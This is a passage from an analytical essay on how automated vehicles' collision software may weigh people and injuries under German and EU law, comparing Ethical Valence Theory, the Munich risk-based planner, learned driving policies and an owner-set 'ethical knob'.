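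The size of this gap depends on how much risk to life triggers the ban, and neither binding text gives a threshold. Almost any collision with a pedestrian carries some chance of death, so if a chance of one in 10,000 is enough, the gap hardly exists. If the danger must be substantial, a slow-moving car could break an old man's wrist to spare a child the same injury without violating the ban. This matters for self-parking cars, which may become the first fully automated vehicles that manufacturers can sell in unlimited numbers in the EU. They move so slowly that most of the people they hit will survive.

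The better reading is that a small risk is enough. The judges in 2006 reasoned that lives have equal value because everyone has dignity in every situation. It would also be odd if a car had to ignore age when deciding who might die but could use it when deciding who gets bruised. A designer can easily avoid the problem by leaving age out of both decisions.

### Ranking injuries under a ban on ranking people

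Ranking injuries still seems to be lawful. The German government's bill requires a rough ranking, since the car must put human life ahead of other interests, such as bodily health and property. The Ethics Commission also thought that programming a car to prefer property damage to injury, and injury to death, could be justified. Neither document ranks injuries in more detail, but the duty to reduce harm gives manufacturers good reason to program a car to choose a sprained finger over a ruptured spleen.

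The Ethics Commission also classified every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong "without exception". That classification doesn't make injury rankings unlawful. The Commission compared automated driving to an airbag that malfunctions and injures someone when it inflates. The injury is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks.

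The ban limits which severity weights a designer can use. It allows averages for each grade of injury, but a car that calculated quality-adjusted life years for each person when lives were at stake would be weighting people by age, which the ban forbids.

German law is less clear about counting people. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, points out that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments", such as preferring one victim to three. The clause on personal characteristics doesn't prohibit them, since the size of a group isn't a characteristic of anyone in it. But that doesn't by itself make it lawful to kill one person to save others. The Ethics Commission noted that a human driver who does so to save several people acts unlawfully in Germany, even if a court may excuse him.

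### A fragile body

The European Commission also wrote in the EU regulation that the vehicle's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should take into account the "vulnerability of road users involved". This may conflict with the ban, because an 80-year-old is more vulnerable than a 20-year-old, and age is a personal characteristic.

The two can be reconciled by reading vulnerability as depending on how someone travels. The regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. A pedestrian of any age has no crumple zone to protect her, but she has one when she travels by car. On this reading, an automated car may treat a pedestrian as easier to injure than a passenger but must treat all pedestrians alike.

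These rules are harder to apply to wheelchair users. The regulation lists them with cyclists and pedestrians among the road users a vehicle must detect, so a wheelchair could count as a way of travelling. But it may also reveal a person's physical constitution, which is on the German list. A car programmed to steer away from wheelchair users on the grounds that they suffer worse injuries would follow the instruction about vulnerability but arguably break the ban.

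Germany's ban on using physical constitution makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that a car which predicts injuries from age isn't weighting people. The argument is that the car counts every death equally and uses age only to estimate how likely each death is. This distinction is fair in theory, and it passes the test of imagining that the two injuries are equal, since the car would then have no preference. But physical constitution matters in a crash mainly because it affects how badly a person gets hurt, so the ban would prohibit little if cars could use it to predict injuries.

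A car may still lawfully recognise a child in normal driving. Children are more likely to run into the road, and slowing down for one avoids a danger without choosing a victim. The ban applies only once the car can no longer avoid endangering somebody.

### Two cases on the road

Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two pedestrians, a woman of 20 or a man of 70. Because of his age, he would have a 15 per cent chance of dying and she would have a 5 per cent chance. This is the same ratio that Goodall cites for drivers. If she has sixty years to live and he has fifteen, 100 such crashes would have these results:

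| Rule | Deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always hit the woman | 5 | 300 |
| Always hit the man | 15 | 225 |
| Choose at random | 10 | 262.5 |

A car that minimised deaths would hit the woman, and one that minimised lost years would hit the man. Most visitors to the Moral Machine would probably have hit him too. Read strictly, the ban prevents the car from following either rule, because both depend on the pedestrians' ages. The car has to treat them as two average adults, so the two options tie. In 100 crashes, five more people would die than if the car minimised deaths. If the ban allowed predictions based on age, the car could hit the woman, but it still couldn't hit the man for having fewer years left.

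In the second case, the car is heading for three cyclists who have fallen in its lane. It can avoid them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill a man. The choice doesn't depend on anyone's personal characteristics, so neither ban applies. The German bill's duty to reduce harm supports swerving, since one death is fewer than three. The Ethics Commission's ninth rule forbids swerving, because the man has nothing to do with the danger, and a human driver who swerved would be acting unlawfully. A manufacturer should therefore program the car to brake and stay in its lane.

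The answer should change if the man would only break his ankle. The bill puts human life above bodily health, and although the Ethics Commission didn't define "sacrifice", a broken ankle that heals is hardly one in its sense. The Commission also didn't define who is uninvolved, but the man on the pavement counts as uninvolved under both tests that Hübner and White proposed.

### Rules elsewhere

Not every government has written a rule of this kind. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles under which automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act itself has no clause on whom a car should spare. The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, in 2020. A car covered by it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another.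 The regulation does not settle how to choose between two collisions, and it does not require manufacturers to make a car swerve from one person into another. The European Commission cited the UN's evolving framework as a reason for adapting its definitions in 2026, but kept its own ban.

In China, rules for intelligent vehicles that took effect in the city of Shenzhen in 2022 cover who pays after a crash. If a driver was present, the driver is liable. If a fully automated car was driving without one, its owner or manager is liable and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect. Such rules affect a manufacturer's costs, but they don't cover how its engineers should compare two victims.

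### Equal worth and the ban on offsetting

One argument for the German rules is that all lives have equal worth, so a car may not count an executive for more than a homeless man. The state approves these vehicles before they go on the road, so approving one that spared executives first would officially support the view that some citizens matter less. This argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on any theory about trolley problems. It also doesn't rule out considering how many people would be hurt, because five people are still more than one when each has equal worth.

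The other claim, that nobody may be offset against anyone else, is more controversial. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the passengers on a hijacked aircraft would be "killed as a means to save others". But the fighter pilot only needs to bring down the aircraft, and he would succeed even if all the passengers escaped by parachute. Under the doctrine of double effect, their deaths are a side effect, like the death of the man on the tram driver's other track. The judges could have relied more on another of their points, that the state would be deciding alone whether innocent people live or die. That point is close to Thomson's appeal to consent, and it doesn't depend on the passengers being used as a means.

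If the passengers really will die within minutes, refusing to shoot down the plane saves none of them, and everyone in the building dies too. The judges reply that a short life has the same protection as a long one, which is consistent but offers little to the people in the building. Their point about uncertainty is more persuasive. The Frankfurt hijacker landed and let the police arrest him. A law that permits shooting will sometimes lead ministers to kill passengers who would have lived, and nobody can predict how often.

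Whom a car will hit, and how badly, is just as uncertain. But unlike the fighter pilot, carmakers write their rule long before anyone is in danger, which is why the Ethics Commission allowed a general rule that reduces injuries. The Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the 2006 judgment, but advised lawmakers to follow it.

### Why not spare the child?

Critics of the ban can point to a car that must hit either a child of 8 or a woman of 80, who are equally likely to die if hit. The child would lose about seventy years of life and the woman perhaps ten, and the woman has already had a long life. Many old people would want the car to spare the child, but German and EU law require it to treat the two as equals.

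One reply is that life-years are a bad basis for the choice because they depend on much more than age. Women live several years longer than men on average, and the rich live longer than the poor. A car that counted remaining years would therefore favour a woman over a man of the same age, a banker over a cleaner, and almost anyone over a cancer patient. To avoid this, a designer would have to ignore every difference except age, and that choice would itself be a judgement about people rather than a neutral count of years.

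A critic can accept this and still defend a preference for the young. Age differs from sex or disability because everyone who grows old was once a child. A rule that favours children could therefore treat everybody equally over a whole life, since a woman of 80 would have had the same protection when she was 8. This is a good argument for a society that has had driverless cars for generations, but it doesn't apply to a woman who is 80 today. She grew up before these cars existed, so the rule would put her at a disadvantage without ever having protected her.

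The ban also matters less than the example suggests, because a car can protect children before any dilemma arises. It can slow down near schools and leave more room around a child on the kerb, and the European Commission already requires cautious driving around vulnerable road users. These measures could save many more children than a rule for choosing between a child and an old woman, without directing the car at anyone.

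The ban loses nothing of value by covering sex and social status, but covering age does real harm. The harm is greatest when a car ignores how fragile an old person is, as in the crash where choosing at random raised the number of deaths from 5 to 10. A government could reduce this harm by letting cars use age to predict injuries but not to value lives. The car would then favour the old over the young when the crash was equally violent for both, which is the opposite of what most Moral Machine visitors chose.

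## Two motion planners: one weighs people's claims, the other spreads risk

A car's motion planner compares the paths the car could take and picks one. An engineer has to turn whatever a government decides about age into numbers that the planner can calculate several times a second. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) did this by sorting road users into classes, and their published example puts children first. A group at the Technical University of Munich left age out and tried to spread risk fairly instead.

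### Claims, classes and moral profiles

Evans and colleagues call their approach Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone near the car has a claim on it not to be hurt, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. This part of the theory ranks injuries. Each person also has a valence, which represents how acceptable the public would find it if the car satisfied her claim. Valences come in classes, so this part ranks people. Evans and colleagues suggested the following order, drawing on the results of the Moral Machine:

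| Class | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian up to 18 |
| B | Pedestrian over 65 |
| C | Passenger up to 18 |
| D | Passenger over 65 |
| E | Pedestrian aged 18 to 65 |
| F | Passenger aged 18 to 65 |

When several people share a vehicle, the vehicle with more people in the higher classes takes priority. A car carrying a child and a 70-year-old outranks a car carrying a child and two 40-year-olds. But the planner doesn't add up injuries, because Evans and colleagues took from Scanlon the idea that each person's claim counts only on her own behalf.

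The ethical program takes over from the car's ordinary driving program only when every available action would endanger the passengers, endanger somebody else or break a traffic rule. It estimates the harm to each person by multiplying their change in speed during the collision by a vulnerability factor, 1 / (1 − P), where P is the chance of a serious injury (AIS 3 or higher) at that speed.

The program also has a limit for each kind of collision, above which it treats the risk as severe. The limit is 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for people in a car that crashes head-on. Evans and colleagues generally set these limits where the chance of a serious injury reaches 10 per cent.

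A moral profile then determines whose harm the car minimises. They describe two:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the highest-ranked road user, unless this puts the car's own passengers at severe risk.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the car's own passengers, unless this puts a higher-ranked road user at severe risk.

### An altruistic car that hits a child

In Evans and colleagues' example, a car carrying a child and two adults is about to crash. It can hit an oncoming Citroën with a child and an elderly passenger inside, a child on foot, or a wall. The child on foot ranks first, the Citroën second and the car itself third.

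The car usually carries out the manoeuvre it chooses, but it may end up in a neighbouring one. If it aims at the child, it has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Citroën instead, with a harm of 8.77 to its own passengers, and a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wall, with a harm of 15.80. Hitting the child does its passengers no harm, so their expected harm is 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46. Evans and colleagues calculated the other figures in much the same way, for two initial speeds:

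| Speed | The car aims at | Harm to its passengers | Harm to the child on foot | Harm to people in the Citroën |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Citroën | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
| 15 m/s | Child | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 7.5 m/s | Citroën | 4.08 | 0.56 | 9.76 |
| 7.5 m/s | Child | 1.12 | 4.51 | 1.08 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 4.86 | 0.56 | 0 |

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car runs over the child to protect them. The egoistic car hits the wall, because both other options would put somebody of higher rank at severe risk. At 7.5 metres per second, the altruistic car instead hits the wall, where its passengers would probably escape serious injury, and the egoistic car hits the child, who would probably escape it too.

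The names are misleading, since the altruistic car makes only small sacrifices and the egoistic car makes only large ones. The limits also make the cars' behaviour change abruptly. An altruistic car protects the child if it would hit the wall at 27 km/h, but at 29 km/h it runs her over to spare its passengers a serious injury risk of just over 10 per cent.

The program never compares the child's injuries with the passengers'. If it did, the harm figures would be a poor guide, because the vulnerability factor in the example is 1.11 for everyone above the limit. A child struck at 51 km/h therefore counts as no worse off than a passenger who hits the wall at the same speed. Pickering and Burnham made a similar mistake when they equated a crash into a barrier with hitting a pedestrian.

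The classes can also decide the outcome. Suppose the Citroën is gone and the egoistic car, with the same family on board, can hit only the pedestrian or the wall at 15 metres per second. If the pedestrian is 17, she belongs to class A and outranks the car, so it hits the wall. If she is 19, she belongs to class E. The car outranks her because it has a child on board, so it hits her, though her injuries would be much the same as at 17.

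### Whether public approval can justify the classes

Evans and colleagues argue that driverless cars need public support to prevent deaths, so designers can't ignore common moral attitudes. But they recognise that these attitudes include prejudice, and they leave it to others to decide which features may count. They acknowledge that the German Ethics Commission's rule would exclude almost every feature except the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist.

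Their argument is a good reason to avoid rules that most people reject, but not to put a 17-year-old above a 19-year-old, because people might just as readily accept a car that treats the two alike. When Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat men and women equally, nearly everyone did. The published order also does badly by its own standard, since it puts last the adult passengers, who buy most cars. A moral profile can still protect them, but then the profile, not the classes, makes the car acceptable to its buyers.

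Evans and colleagues point out that some cultures value the elderly more and others the young, and that local surveys could set the classes. The same crash might then kill an old woman in one country and a child in the next. The old woman could reasonably ask why her life should depend on her neighbours' opinion of old people, and the survey would explain only why her government chose its order.

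### Probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues set out the ideas behind the Munich planner in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021). Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned them into a working program in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and published the code.

The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user the car has detected. If at least one path stays within a maximum acceptable risk, the planner rules out those that exceed it. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. The planner then scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, and the car takes the one with the best score. If no path stays within the limit, the planner scores them on risk alone. It repeats this process at each time step.

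Risk is again probability multiplied by harm, or R = p × H. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how much a collision would change a road user's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kilograms at 15 metres per second, her speed changes by 14.3 metres per second and the car's by 0.7. The planner converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

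H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The formula gives the probability of an injury of AIS grade 3 or higher. Its three coefficients come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, a crash that is certain to cause a serious injury has a harm of 1 whether the victim recovers or dies. The planner can distinguish a bruise from a crushed leg, but it can barely distinguish a terrible crash from an even worse one. It treats death and lifelong disability as equally bad, so leaving out the comparison doesn't make it neutral.

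### Total risk, equality and the worst-off

The risk part of a path's cost is:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle counts, and the four terms are:

| Principle | Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B | Average of everyone's risk |
| Equality | J_E | Average difference between two road users' risks |
| Worst-off | J_M | Greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to the power γ |
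| Responsibility | J_R | Sum of each person's risk times her responsibility r, from 0 to just below 1 |

Geisslinger and colleagues combined the principles because each fails on its own. Minimising total risk can leave one person in great danger. A planner that followed only equality would choose the certain death of two people over a 1 per cent chance of a trivial injury to one of them, because in the first case both face the same risk. A planner that followed only the worst-off rule would inflict a harm of 0.99 on everyone in a crowd to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 1 to a single person.

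Suppose a car is driving between a cyclist and a van. Path 1 passes closer to the cyclist and path 2 closer to the van. The risks are:

| | Cyclist | Car passenger | Van driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| Path 2 | 0 | 5% × 0.3 = 0.015 | 5% × 0.2 = 0.010 |

In 1,000 such drives, path 1 would cause about 8 serious injuries and path 2 about 25. With all weights at 1, γ at 1 and nobody responsible, the planner calculates these costs:

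| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Equality | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Worst-off | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| Sum | 0.808 | 0.318 |

Total risk and equality favour path 1, but the worst-off rule favours path 2 and outweighs them both, because it ignores probability and so its term is far larger. The exponent γ is meant to shrink that term, but it would have to be about 21 before the car took path 1. The car would also take path 1 if the designer gave the worst-off rule about a fiftieth of the weight of the other two. A version of the rule that protected whoever faces the greatest risk, rather than the greatest harm, would choose path 1 without either change, because the cyclist's risk of 0.008 is less than the passenger's 0.015.

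The example assumes that path 2 can't lead to a collision with the cyclist. The planner's predictions follow a normal distribution, which gives every position a probability above zero, so a designer needs a probability cut-off below which a collision doesn't count. Without this cut-off, the cyclist's harm of 0.8 would count on both paths.

The number of bystanders also matters, because the total-risk and equality terms are averages over everyone the car detects. If ten more cars came into view at a safe distance, both terms would shrink while the worst-off term stayed the same. The planner would then give relatively more weight to the worst possible injury, even though the people in danger faced the same risks as before.

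### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The ethical planner gave all the principles equal weight except responsibility, which the researchers left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

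Most risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The risk to the car's passengers was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Other people's risks were clearly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the passengers' risk rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than anyone else because a collision hurts them more.

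The crashes in the simulation support this less well. For pedestrians and cyclists, total harm was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted risks and the small number of crashes, which is plausible. Still, the main benefit for pedestrians and cyclists appears in the planner's own estimates rather than in the injuries the simulation recorded.

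### The same pedestrian under both planners

Suppose a young woman steps into the road against a red light, and a car carrying a family can hit either her or a wall. The egoistic version of Evans and colleagues' car needs information about her age and whether its own passengers include a child. In their original example, it also needs the information that the oncoming Citroën contains a child and an elderly person. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a real car has no information about how many people are in another vehicle, let alone their ages.

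| What the car must know | Ethical Valence Theory | Munich planner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and mass | Yes | Yes |
| On foot or in a vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes, with the published classes | No |
| Who is in another car | Yes, with the published classes | No |
| Who broke a traffic rule | No | Yes, for the responsibility term |

The Munich planner avoids these problems, but it doesn't treat people equally. Its formulas count each vehicle as one road user, so a bus with forty passengers carries the same weight as a car with one. That is a sensible response to missing information.

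Suppose the Munich planner predicts a harm of 0.7 to the young woman if the car hits her and 0.4 to the people in the car if it hits the wall, and that both collisions are certain. With equal weights and no responsibility, hitting her scores 0.35 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.75 and hitting the wall scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0. The planner chooses the lower score, so the car hits the wall whether she is 17 or 19.

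Her crossing on red can change this, because the responsibility term reduces how much her risk counts towards the total. Geisslinger and colleagues defend the term by arguing that people who create a danger should bear more of it, and that pedestrians might otherwise run in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. If a designer used only total risk and responsibility, hitting her would score 0.35 − 0.7r and hitting the wall 0.2, so any r above about 0.21 would send the car into her. With equal weights on all the principles, the car would still head for the wall even at the highest permitted r, because the equality and worst-off terms don't include responsibility.

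The responsibility term therefore ranks people by conduct. This is easier to defend than ranking them by age, since she could have waited for the green light. But the planner can't tell why she crossed. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise the difference between a careless pedestrian and one running for his life, and accept that their software will sometimes miss it. A child or a man with dementia may also break a traffic rule without being to blame. On McMahan's account of liability, their injuries should count in full, so a cautious designer would keep r low for everyone on foot.

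Another problem with the formula in the 2022 preprint is that it divides total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the responsibility term. With ten road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.1 in the first term. If one person's responsibility is 0.3, the second term subtracts 0.3 times her risk, so the sum of the two terms falls as her risk rises. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to guarantee that the car never gains by endangering a responsible person. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would achieve this, and the omission is probably a slip.

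Accounting for vulnerability can also bring back a ranking of people. The harm formula already ranks injuries by predicting worse ones for a cyclist than for a driver. But the planner also assigns every motorised road user a little responsibility based on their vehicle's mass, however well they drive, so it would favour a cyclist over a lorry driver who faced exactly the same risk. That may well be fair, because lorries bring more danger to the road, but it is a judgement about people, and the harm formula already accounts for the cyclist's fragility.

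Neither planner gives special protection to someone who was safe until the car swerved. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that a car, unlike a trolley, has no default path because its software calculates every option. But a person in the next lane could reply that the car was not going to hit her until it changed course. If the car must either kill her or injure five others, with a harm of 0.2 each, total risk is the same on both paths, and the car spares her because of equality and the worst-off rule. If it must kill either her or the five, minimizing the combined cost means killing her as long as total risk has any weight. This conflicts with the Ethics Commission's rule on uninvolved people, unless simply being in traffic makes her involved.

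### Whether real cars ever face these choices

Many people in the industry consider this a distraction. They argue that real cars never face trolley dilemmas, because a car that sees far enough ahead and drives slowly enough can brake. A former Waymo executive repeated this objection in August 2026. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Davnall argued from physics in 2019 that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice in such a dilemma, because swerving uses up grip that the tyres need for braking. They reply that this no longer holds if the people in front of the car are at different distances, since the path with the shortest stopping distance may then not be the safest.

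The objection somewhat weakens Ethical Valence Theory, which applies only when every option is bad. If such cases are extremely rare, a company might reasonably spend its money on better brakes and sensors instead. A program that runs only in such rare emergencies would also be hard to test, and it might switch on by mistake.

This objection is much weaker against the Munich planner, because cars shift risk between people even when nobody is about to crash. When a car drives between a cyclist and a lorry, moving away from the lorry protects the car's passengers but endangers the cyclist. Staying in the middle of the lane is also a choice about how to divide the risk. In a 2014 patent, Google described software that picks a lane position to reduce the car's own risk.

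Each shift is tiny, but a fleet repeats it constantly. Suppose a software update leaves cyclists slightly less room and raises the number of collisions with them from 1 to 1.2 per 10 million kilometres. Over 10 billion kilometres, the fleet would hit 200 more cyclists without any car having faced a dilemma. Human drivers also choose how much room to leave, but no single driver sets the distance for millions of trips.

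Regulators have dealt with this kind of shift before. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the European Union's ban on bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, which increase the danger to pedestrians. Software is harder to regulate, because an inspector can see a bull bar but would need data from millions of kilometres of driving to notice that cars leave cyclists 10 centimetres less space.

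This reply shows that a designer needs some view about how to distribute risk even if trolley dilemmas never happen. The dilemmas can still expose mistakes in that view, as the choice between the cyclist and the van did with the worst-off rule.

### The risk that other drivers see

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to its own car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues this isn't enough, because road users have different information. If a driverless car passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead of him, its sensors may show a safe gap, while he doesn't know the car is coming. The planner in the paper therefore estimates two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's point of view and one from the other person's.

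The researchers compared three versions of the planner. The egoistic version minimises the risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic version minimises it from everyone else's, and the collective version minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep to the planned route and speed. They were tested in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were where traffic merges and 65 were on an American highway. The researchers ran the altruistic and collective versions at three levels of uncertainty, representing how well others could predict the car.

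Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for the vehicle to pass.

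The collective car didn't always drive cautiously. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This seems a sensible way to treat people, and it needs no information about who they are.

The percentages are less impressive than they look because they measure changes in the planner's own risk estimates rather than in injuries, and because the other vehicles in the simulation didn't react to the car. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict a car's movements from someone else's viewpoint are still at an early stage. A real car would have to guess whether a driver had seen it. If it guessed wrongly, it might accelerate into a gap in front of someone looking the other way.

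The paper correctly says that the Munich planner ignores differences in what people can see. It also claims that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side, but the formula for Δv contradicts this by giving the pedestrian in the earlier example twenty times the car's change in speed. The paper mentions a published comment that criticizes the planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and says that these principles can directly oppose each other. The two paths past the cyclist show such a conflict, though a designer who wants to balance several principles has to expect some.

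### Learning from rare dangers

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich group's three main cost terms in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They trained the software in a simulator on recorded American traffic. The software chooses a position on the road, a speed and how far ahead to plan, and conventional controllers steer the car along the resulting path.

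During training, the software earns rewards for keeping to the desired speed and making progress, and it gets a separate ethical risk score for the risks it creates. Training maximizes the rewards while keeping the average risk score below a limit. A multiplier gives the risk score more weight when the software exceeds the limit and less when it stays well within it. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training program replays the most informative ones more often. Li and Okhrin report that their method reduced ethical risk compared with simpler versions and that the software still drove well.

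They say that they treat all road users equally, but their penalties differ by type of road user. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as driving off the road. These penalties don't depend on how badly anyone is hurt, so a gentle bump against a cyclist's wheel loses more points than a head-on crash that kills another driver. This part of the training therefore ranks people by how they travel rather than by their injuries. Collisions do hurt pedestrians and cyclists more on average, but the ethical cost already includes the predicted harm of each collision.

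The penalties are also low. If the score counted only the reward for arriving and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, and every trip ended in one or the other, driving would score higher than standing still until the chance of a hit reached 62.5 per cent. Nearly all of pedestrians' protection therefore has to come from the limit on ethical cost. This limit applies to the average over many drives, so software that meets it could still make a terrible choice in a rare emergency.

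After such a crash, an investigator could recalculate the costs in the Munich planner and see which principle had determined the path. The learned software used ethical costs only during training, so there is no such calculation to inspect when it chooses a path. The investigator could read the penalties of 10 and 15, but they wouldn't explain why the car turned towards one person rather than another.

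## Letting the owner or manufacturer choose whom the car protects

Engineers chose the weights in the Munich planner and the penalties in Li and Okhrin's training program, and passengers would probably never see either. Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics, thought that engineers have no right to make some of these choices. His *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014) described the tunnel problem. A driverless car with one person on board is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its occupant.

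Millar compared the occupant to a patient. Doctors let a patient with cancer decide whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decide whether to be resuscitated. An engineer who fixes the car's response makes an end-of-life decision for the occupant without asking her, which Millar called "paternalism by design". A very old woman might prefer to die rather than kill a child, while many other people would save themselves, and Millar thought both choices reasonable. Doctors assume consent for minor matters, and he thought designers should likewise ask only when the choice is serious enough.

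The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life. A reader commenting on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, in which the philosopher Roger Crisp replied to Millar, suggested a closer comparison with two patients who need the same organ and whose doctors let one of them decide who gets it. That seems right. Autonomy gives the occupant a strong claim to sacrifice herself, but a much weaker one to have the child killed.

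Crisp also doubted Millar's premise that the tunnel problem has no right answer. Millar thought it absurd to let someone choose a car that swerves only to avoid males, so he accepted that some answers are wrong. Crisp found it simpler to suppose that a right answer exists but nobody knows it. An unsure owner then has a reason to choose the wall, because many people think it wrong to kill the child, but few think that a driver who gives up her own life for a child acts wrongly. Another reader replied that people admire the sacrifice because it is voluntary, and would not approve of forcing it on anyone. Crisp's argument therefore works better as advice to an owner than as a rule for a manufacturer.

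Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* reports an online poll of readers on the tunnel problem. About 64 per cent said the car should save its occupant by carrying on and killing the child. Asked who should decide, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent the manufacturer or designer. The organisers had expected people to find the question hard, but about 48 per cent found it easy. Those people were divided between the two answers, so finding the question easy is little evidence that an answer is right.

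### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a knob that would let a car's owner choose whom it protects. The simplest version has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it always does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. The owner could turn the knob before each trip, for example when she has a child on board. If her own life isn't at stake, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

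Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also described a knob with a continuous range of settings. The owner gives her own life a weight x between 0 and 1, and everyone else's life gets the weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and takes the path with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the owner, and driving on has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would swerve.

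The far end of the dial is alarming. If driving on is certain to kill one pedestrian, the formula gives these limits on the risk that the car will accept for its passenger:

| Setting x | Passenger's life relative to pedestrian's | Car kills the pedestrian if the passenger's risk of death exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

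At the most selfish setting, the car would run over a pedestrian even if swerving had a 98 per cent chance of hurting nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubted that this would be lawful and left it to each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be.

Their main argument for the knob was legal. In many countries, the defence of necessity can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger she did not cause. A driver who runs over several pedestrians rather than die may be able to use it. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, so a court may well refuse to excuse her. With a knob, the person in danger makes the choice, so the defence might apply again. The car's user could still have to pay compensation, and the manufacturer would share the liability if its knob allowed an illegal setting.

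The knob ranks people by whether they are inside or outside the car, so a designer would still have to supply the injury ranking. With the official American severity fractions, a moderate injury counts as 0.047 and a serious one as 0.105. A car that must cause either a moderate injury to its passenger or a serious injury to a pedestrian would injure the pedestrian at any setting above about 0.69.

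The knob also doesn't settle how to add injuries. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that must either paralyse both of a pedestrian's legs, with a weight of 0.6, or leave three passers-by without the use of one leg each, with a weight of 0.3 each. Adding the weights favours protecting the passers-by, by 0.9 to 0.6, while the worst-off rule favours protecting the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues call protecting the pedestrian arguable but "very debatable".

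### A menu of six ethical theories

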